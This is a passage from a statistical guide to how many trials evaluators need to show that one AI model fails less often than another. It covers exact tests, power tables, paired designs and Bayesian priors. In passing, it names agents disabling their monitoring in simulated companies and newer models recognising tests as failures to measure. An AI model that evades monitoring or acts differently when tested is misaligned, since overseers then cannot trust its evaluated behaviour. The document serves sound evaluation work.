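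If A has K failures and B has none, the chance of that split between equally safe models is (1/2)ᴷ. Four failures by A give 1 in 16, or 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Five give 1 in 32, or 3.1%. A two-sided test, which allows for either model being the safer one, doubles the probability, so A needs six failures to get below 5%. Each failure by B raises the number A needs, which in a one-sided test is seven if B has one failure and nine if B has two.

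Five failures by one model and none by the other are equally strong evidence that the second is safer, whether each model had 500 trials or 5 million. The number of trials affects only how likely those failures are to occur. Vaccine researchers also compare case counts. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports that in the main trial of the BioNTech–Pfizer vaccine, 8 of 17,411 vaccinated participants fell ill, compared with 162 of 17,511 in the control group. The evidence for the vaccine comes from how those 170 cases were split between the groups. By the conditional test, the vaccinated group's risk was less than a tenth of the control group's at 95% confidence. *A Population-Based HIV Vaccine Efficacy Trial Design* describes a trial planned around a number of infections, because its power depends on how many participants acquire HIV.

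The test also works for unequal numbers of trials. If A completes nA trials, B completes nB, and the models are equally safe, B will have nB / (nA + nB) of the failures on average. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* used this method to monitor intussusception, a rare and severe form of bowel obstruction. For one comparison, it counted vaccine cases only in the first 7 days after a dose but placebo cases over 42 days, so it lowered the vaccine group's expected share from 0.5 to 0.171.

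Evaluators can test a stronger or weaker claim by changing the threshold for B's share of the failures. If B fails half as often as A, a third of the failures should be B's. To show that pB is below pA / 2, evaluators need B's share to be low enough that it would be unlikely if the true share were a third. The next table gives the number of failures A must have if B has none, at the one-sided 5% level with equal numbers of trials.

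| Claim | Failures A must have if B has none |
|---|---|
| pB < 2 × pA | 3 |
| pB < 1.25 × pA | 4 |
| pB < pA | 5 |
| pB < pA / 2 | 8 |
| pB < pA / 10 | 32 |

### Whether three failures against none are enough

The conditional test is conservative because counts are whole numbers. No split of five failures has a probability of exactly 5%, so the test uses the split with a 3.1% probability, which keeps its false-positive rate below the 5% limit. Gu, Ng and colleagues simulated the test in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* for the balanced case, with between 11 and 60 expected failures. In 66% of their settings, the actual false-positive rate was 4% or lower.

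Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, propose an alternative called the E-test. It estimates the common failure rate from the data, then adds up the probabilities of all results, with any total number of failures, in which the two counts differ by at least as much as those observed. They compare the two tests on an example from 1940, in which one sample of clover seed contained no weed seeds before shipping and another contained three on arrival. The two-sided P-value is 25% under the conditional test but 8.8% under the E-test. For a one-sided claim, the E-test's P-value halves to 4.4%, so three failures against none would be enough to call B safer.

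The mid-p correction, an intermediate method, counts only half the probability of the observed split, so four failures against none are enough. The minimum is three, four or five failures depending on the test, and evaluators who choose the test after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the answer they want.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson prefer the E-test because it has more power and its false-positive rate seldom exceeds the stated level, and then only slightly. For catastrophic failures, there is still a good reason to prefer the conditional test. The E-test's 5% is an average over all possible outcomes, including the many comparisons in which neither model fails and nobody claims that either is safer. When two equally safe models have exactly three failures between them, all three belong to A one time in eight. Someone deciding whether to release B after seeing three failures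 may reasonably care more about that one-in-eight chance than about the 5% average.

### How many trials each size of improvement takes

A significant result requires at least five failures, so planning for an average of five is not enough. If A is expected to fail five times, it fails at least five times in only 56% of tests. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with eight test cases, corrects an earlier draft that confused a test's resolution, the smallest P-value it can produce, with its power. Power is the chance of a significant result, and calculating it requires assuming how large the true difference is. With eight cases, a two-sided test could reach significance with six wins and no losses, but it had 80% power only if the better system had about an 80% chance of winning each case.

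The number of trials therefore depends on how much safer B really is. In the simplest case, B never fails, and the evaluators need A to fail at least five times. A Poisson count has an 80% chance of reaching five when its mean is 6.7, so they need about 6.7/pA trials on each model.

If B fails sometimes, a normal approximation gives a general formula. The difference between the two counts has mean n × (pA − pB) and variance n × (pA + pB). For 80% power at the one-sided 5% level, the mean has to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard deviations above zero. Squaring that sum gives 6.18, so

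n = 6.18 × (pA + pB) / (pA − pB)²

This is one of several formulas that Gu and colleagues derive. If r is the ratio pB / pA, the formula becomes

n = 6.18 × (1 + r) / (1 − r)² × 1/pA

The table gives the results at 80% power. The first two rows use the exact conditional test because the approximation is poor when B has almost no failures. The other rows use the approximation.

| What is true of B | Claim to show | Trials per model | Expected failures, both models | pA = 1 in 100 | pA = 1 in 10,000 | pA = 1 in 1,000,000 |
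|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | pB < pA | 6.7/pA | 7 | 670 | 67,000 | 6.7 million |
| Fails a tenth as often as A | pB < pA | 9.2/pA | 10 | 920 | 92,000 | 9.2 million |
| Fails half as often | pB < pA | 37/pA | 56 | 3,700 | 370,000 | 37 million |
| Fails 20% less often | pB < pA | 280/pA | 500 | 28,000 | 2.8 million | 280 million |
| Fails equally often | pB < 2 × pA | 26/pA | 52 | 2,600 | 260,000 | 26 million |

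A large improvement takes far fewer trials to detect than a small one, because the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two failure rates. If B fails a tenth as often as A, the test needs little more than the minimum number of trials. Detecting a 20% reduction takes thirty times as many trials as detecting that 90% reduction. Even the smallest test needs, on each model, more than twice the 3/pA trials that would bound a single model's failure rate at pA.

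The expected number of failures matters as much as the number of trials. A test that can detect a halving of the failure rate will typically record about 37 failures by A and 18 by B. Evaluators can let 55 failures happen if each one is an agent disabling its monitoring in a simulated company. If nobody has ever seen A fail, evaluators cannot calculate 1/pA, so they have no basis for choosing a sample size from the table.

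Testing for very rare failures takes impractically long. If pA is one in a million, testing for a halved failure rate takes 74 million trials across the two models. At one minute per trial, 1,000 copies running continuously would need 51 days.

The exact conditional test requires slightly more trials than the approximation, about 40/pA rather than 37/pA to detect a halving of the failure rate. A table in Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's paper agrees with this figure. When one system averages four failures per unit of testing and the other averages two, the conditional test needs ten units of each for 80% power, which gives 40 expected failures from the worse system. Their E-test also needs ten units.

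Kaur's figure of 3,679 prompts per model to detect a halving from 1% comes from the same approximation. The formula gives 3,710. Replacing each Poisson variance with the slightly smaller binomial variance, p × (1 − p), gives 3,679. A two-sided test needs 4,670. None of the eight public suites Kaur examined is large enough. Their power to detect this halving ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the SafetyBench subset, with 2,100. Power is 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

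Even these figures overstate the power of the small suites, because Kaur simulated a test based on the normal approximation, under which three failures against none is significant. The conditional test requires at least five against none. A model with a 1% failure rate averages 2.5 failures in 250 prompts and seldom reaches five, so XSTest's power under the conditional test would be only about 4%.

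Evaluators need more trials to show that B is safer by a given margin than to show only that pB < pA. If B actually fails a tenth as often as A, they need nearly 20/pA trials per model to show that it fails less than half as often, about twice as many as they need to show only that it is safer. Using the stricter one-sided 2.5% level that medical regulators use raises the approximate figures by 27%.

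### Showing that B is no worse

Developers often need to show only that a new model is no less safe than the last. This weaker claim usually takes nearly as many trials as showing that the new model is safer. If the two models are equally safe and the non-inferiority margin is a factor of two, the test has to distinguish a ratio of 1 from a ratio of 2. The formulas of Gu and colleagues give between 26/pA and 31/pA trials per model, depending on the approximation, and the exact conditional test needs about 29/pA, compared with 37/pA for detecting a halving.

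A factor of two is a loose margin for catastrophic harm. With a margin of 1.25, each model needs about 250/pA trials, almost as many as it takes to detect a 20% improvement. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 2.5 million trials per model. If B actually fails half as often as A, evaluators need only about 10/pA trials to show that it fails no more than twice as often.

To avoid this, many teams test for a difference and, when they find none, report that the models are equally safe. This is a mistake because a small test will miss most differences. Suppose A fails on 1% of prompts and B on 2%, and evaluators run both on 520 prompts. The conditional test will detect that B is worse only about 29% of the time. The other 71% of the time, the evaluators would report "no significant difference" even though B fails twice as often as A.

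*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this error in studies of how much a model helps people cause harm. It recommends following a non-significant result with an equivalence test. Researchers set a lower and an upper bound in advance, then run two one-sided tests, one for each bound, to show that the effect lies between them. A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two, because it isn't a problem if B is much safer.

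Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend 95% power instead of the conventional 80%, arguing that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That argument applies to a test that looks for harm, where low power lets bad models pass. In a non-inferiority test, a bad model passes only through a false positive, and low power makes good models more likely to fail. Raising the power to 95% increases the approximate sample sizes by 75% in either kind of test, so a test for a doubling or halving needs many more cases, for a benefit that depends on which kind of test it is.

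### When A's failure rate is already known

If A is an older model, its record may be long enough for evaluators to treat pA as known. The comparison then becomes a test of B against a fixed limit, with L equal to pA. If B completes 3/pA trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is below pA, and the evaluators can conclude that B is safer without running new trials of A.

As with any zero-failure test, a model only twice as safe as the limit will usually fail. To give such a model an 80% chance of passing, evaluators have to run B for about 19/pA trials and allow up to 12 failures. In that test, a model as bad as A would average 19 failures and have a 5% chance of passing, while a model twice as safe would average fewer than 10 and have an 82% chance.

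Knowing pA saves about three quarters of the work. Detecting a halving takes 19/pA trials in total, instead of 74/pA spread over two models.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems within the conditions they are designed for, recommends planning in the same way. It assumes that the true failure rate is about half the permitted rate and calculates the number of test cases from the two error rates, but it reverses their usual labels. The significance level α limits the risk of rejecting a system that has half the permitted failure rate, and β limits the risk of accepting one that does not. Limiting the chance of passing an unsafe model to 5% therefore requires setting β, not α, to 5%.

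In practice, nobody knows pA exactly. If A's record contains ten failures, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 5 to 18, so the true rate could be half the estimate. Evaluators who compare another model with the estimated rate could then find it twice as safe as A when it is no safer. The conditional test avoids this problem by accounting for the uncertainty in A's record. Suppose A has completed ten times as many trials as B, and B has no failures. If the two models had equal failure rates, B would be expected to have 1/11 of all the failures, so the result is significant only if A has at least 32. That is an average of 3.2 failures in as many trials as B completed, slightly more than the 3 that evaluators would need if they knew pA exactly.

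The next table shows how many trials of B are needed to detect that it has half A's failure rate, when A has had more trials than B. It uses a formula from Gu and colleagues, again at 80% power.

| Length of A's record relative to B's | Trials needed on B | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 37/pA | 74/pA |
| 2 times | 29/pA | 86/pA |
| 4 times | 24/pA | 122/pA |
| 10 times | 22/pA | 240/pA |

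Running extra trials on A is wasteful if evaluators have to run all the trials themselves. If A's record already exists, it can reduce the number of trials needed on B by up to about 45%, with most of that reduction coming from the first fourfold increase in A's trials. The older trials must use the same cases, elicitation and judge as the new ones.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson give an engineering example of this design. An airline has 20 planes with an old component, which fails about four times per 100 flying hours, and 10 planes with a new one that is believed to fail half as often. An earlier calculation gave 1,950 hours for the first fleet and 975 for the second to achieve 90% power. They find that the exact conditional test needs 2,026 and 1,013 hours, while the E-test needs 1,886 and 943. At the assumed rates, the airline would record about 80 failures of the old component and 20 of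 the new one in a trial this long.

### Running both models on the same cases

The calculations so far have treated the two sets of trials as independent. Evaluators can instead run A and B on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Each case has one of four outcomes: both models fail, neither fails, only A fails, or only B fails. Cases on which the models agree cancel out, so the difference pA − pB equals the probability that only A fails minus the probability that only B fails.

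McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the cases in which one model fails and the other succeeds. If the models are equally safe, each of these cases is as likely to be a failure by A as by B, so the probabilities are again those of fair coin tosses. The minimum is also the same. If B never fails where A succeeds, a one-sided test needs five cases in which only A fails, and a two-sided test needs six.

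In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) apply an exact one-sided version of the test to language models compressed to make them cheaper to run. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that stores part of its working memory at lower precision. Over 25,282 questions, accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent would make that drop hard to distinguish from noise. But the two versions differed on only 9% of the questions, and among those the compressed version was wrong significantly more often (P-value 0.002%). They estimate that for typical compressed models, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look 2.2 times as large as it is.

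Pairing helps less when failures are rare. If d is the probability that the models differ on a case, the approximate number of cases is

n = 6.18 × d / (pA − pB)²

When the models fail on unrelated cases, d is almost exactly pA + pB, so the formula is the same as before and pairing doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. Pairing helps most when A fails every case that B fails, because d then shrinks to pA − pB. All the differing cases then count in B's favour, and the evaluators need enough trials to expect 6.7 of them.

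| What is true of B | Cases needed if failures are unrelated | Cases needed if A fails wherever B does |
|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 6.7/pA | 6.7/pA |
| Fails a tenth as often as A | 9.2/pA | 7.5/pA |
| Fails half as often | 37/pA | 13/pA |
| Fails 20% less often | 280/pA | 34/pA |

Pairing therefore helps most when the improvement is small, such as a minor update that fixes a few of A's failures and introduces none. It makes almost no difference when the improvement is large, because the models then differ on most of A's failures. Pairing cannot reduce the number of cases required below 6.7/pA, because it removes noise due to the choice of cases but does not produce more failures.

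How much the failures overlap depends on why they happen. If both models reliably fail on the same requests, pairing cancels out those failures. If each model has a small random chance of failing on any request, the two will almost never fail on the same one. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice on the same questions, with settings that should have made its answers repeatable, 1.3% of the scores changed. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. A case on which A fails and B does not may therefore give a different result if someone runs it again.

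A sample size that suits a paired study of common outcomes can be far too small for rare ones. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without an added safety layer in simulated conversations with people at risk of harming themselves or others. They calculated that 197 conversations per model would give McNemar's test 80% power to detect a small-to-moderate effect. This was reasonable for their outcome, since the models' chances of responding appropriately without the layer were 28% and 63%. But they defined the effect as 0.20 on Cohen's h, a scale on which the same effect size means a smaller percentage-point difference when rates are near zero. For a model that fails 1% of the time, an effect of that size means eliminating its failures. Such a model would fail about twice on average in 197 cases, with less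 than a 2% chance of reaching the six failures that a two-sided test needs for a significant result.

Since only differing cases count, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases on which the models are unlikely to differ. They ran the original Llama model ten times, with some randomness, on a set of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which its score never changed. Removing those questions cut the test almost in half and kept 86% of the differing cases for one compressed version and 89% for another.

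This filter is risky in a safety comparison because it discards the cases on which A, the older model, never fails. If B fails in a new way, those failures would appear in the discarded cases, so B would look safer than it is. Running the pilot on B as well as A would reduce the problem. For the rarest failures, however, neither model is likely to fail in a pilot of ten runs per case, and the filter would then remove every case in the test.

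## Planning the test with a Bayesian prior

Someone deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know the probability that its unknown failure probability, p, is below the limit, which a confidence bound does not give. To calculate it, evaluators start with a prior, a probability distribution for p before the test. They then combine the prior with the test results to get the posterior, the distribution for p after the test.

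### From a prior to a number of trials

The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which makes the arithmetic easy. Beta(a, b) gives each value of p a weight proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and has a mean of a / (a + b). The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so multiplying the two simply adds n to b. The posterior is Beta(a, b + n), or Beta(a + k, b + n − k) if the model fails k times. The prior therefore has the same effect as results from an imaginary earlier test, with a counting as failures and b as clean trials. Statisticians call these pseudo-trials.

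When a is 1, the posterior probability that p is below the limit L has a simple form:

1 − (1 − L)^(b + n)

Setting this to 95% gives the classical formula with b + n in place of n. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, b + n must be at least 2,995.

A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. It requires 2,994 clean trials, one fewer than the classical plan. Plans that allow failures also require one fewer trial with the flat prior, such as 4,741 instead of 4,742 when one failure is allowed.

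Now suppose the evaluators have reason to expect about one failure in 2,000 trials and choose Beta(1, 2000). They need only 995 clean trials, 1,999 fewer than with the flat prior, because Beta(1, 2000) adds that many more clean pseudo-trials. Before anyone runs a trial, this prior gives an 86% probability that p is below the limit, so the test only has to raise that probability to 95%.

A strong enough prior can make the test almost irrelevant. Waller and Martz (1977), in *A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure*, apply the same method to failures per hour in components of nuclear reactor safety systems. In their example, engineers want a 70% probability that a component's failure rate is at most two per million hours. The engineers' prior judgement is worth one pseudo-failure in 600,000 pseudo-hours. That prior alone gives a probability of 69.9%, so the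 component needs only 1,987 hours of testing without a failure to reach 70%. Waller and Martz had rounded the pseudo-hours down from about 603,400. Without the rounding, their formula gives a negative test length, which they interpret to mean that no further testing is needed.

### Consumer's and producer's risk with a prior

A plan that promises 95% posterior probability does not offer the same protection as a classical plan at 95% confidence. Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, set out three definitions of the consumer's risk:

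- **Classical:** the chance that a model exactly at the limit passes
- **Average:** the chance that a model passes if its failure rate is at or above the limit, weighted by the prior
- **Posterior:** the chance that a model that has passed is at or above the limit

For the 995-trial plan with the Beta(1, 2000) prior, these risks are 37%, 25% and 5%. A regulator who distrusts the prior would focus on the 37% risk.

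The producer's risk can be defined in the same ways. If the prior is right, the model has a 67% chance of completing the 995 trials without a failure. If it fails the test, there is a 69% chance that its failure rate is below the limit. So if the evaluators believe their prior, a single failure in a zero-failure test is weak evidence that the model is unacceptable.

As in classical plans, a longer test is harder to pass. In Waller and Martz's example, the component has a 99.7% chance of passing the 1,987-hour test. Raising the required probability from 70% to 95% lengthens the test to about 898,000 hours and cuts the chance of passing to 40%.

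The flat prior is a poor guide to that chance. Under it, a model has only a 1 in 2,995 chance of completing 2,994 trials without a failure, and a developer who believed this would never run the test. Wilson and Farrow solve this problem with two priors. They use a design prior, which describes what the producer believes, to decide how long the test should be, and an analysis prior to decide whether the product has passed. The analysis prior can be sceptical, giving only a 5% probability beforehand that the product meets its target.

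Wilson and Farrow apply this to emergency diesel generators that should fail on no more than 4% of demands. The design prior gives an 80% probability that a generator meets the target. For a 50% chance of passing, the test needs 227 trials with a classical analysis and 279 with a sceptical prior. No test can raise the chance of passing much above 80%, because a generator that misses the target should fail. With 100,000 trials, the chance is 79.4%. When they add records from 63 generators at American nuclear plants to the design prior, the required numbers of trials fall to 74 and 141, because the records make the producer more confident of passing a test that is no easier to pass.

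In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) use two years of Californian records, mainly Waymo's, to plan road tests. A failure is a disengagement, in which the system detects a fault and the driver has to take over. They choose the number of cars, the length of the test and the number of disengagements allowed by weighing both risks against the chance of acceptance and the testing time. In one version of their model the failure rate is constant, and in another it can change as developers update the system.

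### What can justify pseudo-trials

Using a Beta(1, 2000) prior amounts to assuming about as much evidence as 2,000 relevant trials without a failure. The best justification is a real record of about that size, such as the developer's earlier runs of the same model under the same test conditions. Results from an earlier version of the model might also count, but as fewer pseudo-trials.

Shrivastava and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Applying Bayesian Reliability Demonstration Testing to Downhole Electronics*, work on electronics for oil and gas wells, where a module may have to last more than 25 years at high temperature. They give four conditions for using earlier results. The new product must use similar or better technology, and the earlier test must have been at least as harsh as the new one. The two test designs must rest on similar assumptions, and the products must be expected to fail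 in similar ways. Shrivastava and Balasubramanian warn against using "hopeful thinking" as prior information.

The paper's own prior comes from four earlier products with estimated reliabilities of 99.5%, 99.3%, 96.4% and 92.8%. By the paper's formulas, this prior is equivalent to about 28 pseudo-units, including slightly less than one pseudo-failure. At 80% confidence, it cuts the required sample from 51 units to 16 for a reliability target of 96.9%, but only from 182 to 130 for a target of 99.1%. The reduction is proportionally smaller because the 28 pseudo-units are a smaller share of the sample the stricter target requires. Two of the four earlier products fell short of the 96.9% target, so there is a real chance that the next one will too, which the average doesn't show.

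The condition about failure modes is the hardest for language models to meet, because safety in conversation does not carry over to the use of software tools. If a new model is better than the old one at recognising tests, the old model's record may be weak evidence of how the new one will behave in use.

DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, a guidance document for American military testing, allows a prior to draw on any earlier test data but requires analysts to weight the data by relevance. Test plans must state the source and quality of the prior information. The guidance rules out priors so strong that the new test could hardly change the conclusion. Waller and Martz's example, in which the test raises the probability from 69.9% to 70%, would be hard to defend under that rule.

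### The probability that B is safer

With a prior for each model, evaluators can calculate the probability that pB is below pA, even if neither model has failed. Suppose both priors are flat and independent, and A and B complete nA and nB trials without a failure. The result is

Pr(pB < pA) = (nB + 1) / (nA + nB + 2)

If both models complete the same number of trials without a failure, the formula gives a 50% probability that B is safer, however many trials they ran. To reach 95%, B needs about 19 times as many failure-free trials as A. For example, if A completes 300 trials without a failure and B completes 5,718, the probability that B is safer is 95%, and swapping the test lengths would change it to 5%.

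The calculation is correct, but the 95% comes entirely from how much the evaluators tested each model. A flat prior assumes that both models probably fail often, and A has had fewer trials to counter that assumption. With a Beta(1, 2000) prior for both models, the same two records give 77%. A developer could therefore raise the calculated probability that its new model is safer just by testing that model more.

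Failures by A make the probability much more informative. If both models complete the same large number of trials and A fails K times while B never fails, then with flat priors

Pr(pB < pA) = 1 − (1/2)^(K + 1)

| Failures by A, none by B | Probability that B is safer | One-sided P-value, conditional test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 3.1% |

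The Bayesian calculation reaches 95% with four failures, while the conditional test needs five. The choice of default prior also matters less than it did for unequal clean records. Switching to Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common default, raises the result for five failures against none from 98.4% to 99.3%.

Evaluators can use the same posterior to calculate the probability that B fails less than half as often as A, which is a stronger claim. With flat priors, this probability is 91% if A fails five times and B never fails. A would have to fail seven times, with B still at zero, for it to reach 95%. All of these figures assume that pA and pB are unrelated, but A's record can be evidence about B if the models are similar.

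An overall comparison can hide differences between types of cases. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own Beta prior and ran it many times. They compared answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, on 80 prompts. A judge preferred each model about half the time overall, but GPT-4o mini won more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts, and GPT-4.1 nano did so on about 20 others. Two models with equal failure rates could likewise be dangerous on different requests.

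### How much evidence a clean record carries

Kaur takes a simpler approach that considers only two possible failure rates. One is an elevated rate, pu, and the other is an acceptable rate, r × pu, where r is a fraction such as one half. Evaluators start with odds that the risk is elevated. After n clean trials, they multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio

Λ = ((1 − pu) / (1 − r × pu))ⁿ

which is about e^(−n × pu × (1 − r)) when failures are rare. A ratio near 1 means that the result has barely changed the odds. Suppose the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, the acceptable rate is half that, and the model completes 520 prompts without a failure. The ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of elevated risk only from 50% to 44%.

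The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into changes in the odds of elevated risk, with r again equal to one half.

| Elevated failure rate | Odds after a clean record | Odds after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | divided by 3.7 | divided by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.95 |
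| 1 in 100,000 | divided by 1.003 | multiplied by 1.99 |

A clean record is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because a model with the elevated rate would probably have produced one too. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 trials and r at one half, a clean record cuts the odds by less than half if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

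One failure and a clean record carry equal evidence when the elevated rate is about

ln(1/r) / (2n × (1 − r))

This crossing rate is 1 in 750 for 520 prompts and about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts. One failure changes the odds more than a clean record does at rates below it, and less at rates above it. Kaur argues from this that safety benchmarks are worth more than their critics allow.

That argument needs a qualification, because a clean record outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the elevated rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. At 1 in 375, twice the crossing rate, one failure is not evidence either way. Above that, one failure favours the acceptable rate, because an elevated rate would have produced more failures. At 1 in 100, for example, the model with the elevated rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean record and a single failure both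 point towards safety.

Considering only two rates also limits what evaluators can learn from a failure. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a failure in 520 prompts is only 0.5% under that rate and half that under the acceptable one. Evaluators who saw a failure would naturally conclude that the model fails far more often than either hypothesis assumes. Kaur's ratio can only double the odds of the elevated rate over the acceptable one, while a Beta prior would let them move towards higher rates. Kaur separately considers whether a model can produce a harmful output at all, and a reproduced failure is much stronger evidence on that question.

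### Setting the threshold from costs

Kaur derives the strength of evidence required for release from the costs of the two errors. Let C be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds of elevated risk after the test are at most 1/C. If the odds before the test are O, the likelihood ratio has to be no larger than

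τ = 1 / (C × O)

and the number of clean trials needed is about

n = ln(1/τ) / (pu × (1 − r))

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, starts from even odds and sets r to one half. The test then needs 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

The length of the test grows only logarithmically with how much worse an unsafe release is than a delay, much as it does with the confidence level in a classical plan. If an unsafe release were 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the test for an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 would only double in length, to about 18,400 trials.

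The hardest choice is r. If r is one half, the acceptable model causes half as much harm as the unsafe one, so it is hard to justify treating one release as fine and the other as a hundred times worse than a delay. A wider gap is easier to defend and easier to test. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is a tenth of that, about 5,100 clean trials are enough.

Kaur's two hypotheses both concern a single model's level of risk. They are easy to mistake for a comparison of two models because r is called the improvement ratio and its usual value, one half, matches the reductions that developers report. A clean record for B can favour 0.05% over 0.1% without giving any information about pA. If evaluators already know that pA is 0.1%, they can use the ratio to ask whether B is as bad as A or half as bad. Otherwise, they have to compare pairs of rates, and two equally long clean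 records are just as likely under one pair as under the same pair swapped.

### When the prior decides the result

The main objection to Bayesian plans is that a test record with no failures contains so little information that the prior largely determines the conclusion. Reports that faulty software had caused two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max prompted Singpurwalla and Lai (2020) to write *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*. They ask how probable it is that a product will never fail, given that it has succeeded in all n trials.

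If every possible number of future failures is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the product always works is zero after n successes, however large n is. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed putting extra weight on the product always working and on it always failing. With a quarter of the weight on each, the probability after n successes is (n + 1) / (n + 3). A prior from José Bernardo that puts half the weight on perfect reliability gives (n + 1) / (n + 2). After 299 clean trials, the three priors give 0%, 99.3% and 99.7%.

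Much smaller changes to the prior also matter. If someone gives a 1% probability to the model being perfect and spreads the other 99% evenly over all failure rates, the same 299 clean trials raise that 1% to 75%. This happens because a perfect model would always pass all 299 trials, while such a result is very unlikely under the flat part of the prior.

A common reply is to use a flat prior and let the data determine the answer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses flat priors for intervals on language model benchmarks, so that strong beliefs about a model do not affect its error bars. This works well for ordinary accuracy scores, but a flat prior is far from neutral for rare failures, because it gives a 99.9% probability that the model's failure rate is above 1 in 1,000.

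The problem gets worse if each prompt has its own flat prior. Suppose a model gives ten harmless responses to each of 100 prompts. Its estimated failure rate then averages 8.3%, although it has not failed in 1,000 responses. A single flat prior for the pooled responses gives 0.1%. Kher and colleagues report that their method works with only a few responses per prompt, but they tested it on questions that need much less precision, such as whether a model refuses a prompt more than 95% of the time.

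A better reply is to report how much the answer depends on the prior. Waller and Martz did this in 1977 by calculating how their result would change if their engineers had misjudged the range of plausible failure rates. The engineers had put 5% of the probability in each tail, which meant that a system that passed the test had a 70% probability of meeting the requirement. If each tail should have held 2.5%, that probability was 75%, and if each should have held 10%, it was 66%.

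The next table does the same for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The sceptical prior gives the claim about a 5% chance before testing, following Wilson and Farrow's rule.

| Prior | Probability that p is below the limit, before testing | After 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 63% | 2,994 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2% | 84% | about 1,920 |
| Informative, Beta(1, 2000) | 86% | 95% | 995 |
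| Sceptical, Beta(5, 2000) | 5% | 19% | about 7,150 |

After 1,000 clean trials, the four probabilities range from 19% to 95%, so a report that gave only the 95% would be misleading. After 10,000, all four are above 99%, and the choice among these priors hardly matters. Where evaluators can run about 10/L trials, they can largely answer the objection with data. They cannot run that many for the rarest harms, so the disagreement about the prior remains.

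Readers can also work backwards from a published result to the prior it implies. Suppose a developer reports 300 clean trials and claims a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With a prior of the form Beta(1, b), b would have to be about 2,694, which means the developer was already 93% sure of this before the test. Readers can then ask what evidence supported the 93%. If nobody can justify a complete prior, evaluators can look for the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with the few beliefs they can defend would produce, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) do in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

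## Using the older model's record as evidence for the newer one

An older model has often completed far more trials than its replacement, and developers would like some of that record to count towards the new model. Regulators already allow similar arguments. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes two examples. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can use a simplified approval process, 510(k), by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. French railway law requires a system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety after a change.

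According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the standard IEC 61508 accepts a "proven in use" argument, which relies on a good record in service, only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They suggest that this is too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability and the old record is usually still relevant, though a little less so. Guidelines that do accept old evidence do not specify how much weight it should get, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) points out in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*.

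These researchers calculate that weight with conservative Bayesian inference, the search for the worst conclusion that an assessor's few justified beliefs allow.

### What a single belief can support

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, began with a simple case. Suppose the only belief an assessor can justify is that a model's failure probability p is at most g, with a doubt of δ:

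Pr(p ≤ g) = 1 − δ

Many priors fit this belief. The worst one puts all its probability on just two values of p. It puts 1 − δ on g, the highest rate that the belief allows, and puts the doubt δ on a higher rate, z. After n clean trials, the chance that the model fails its next trial is at most

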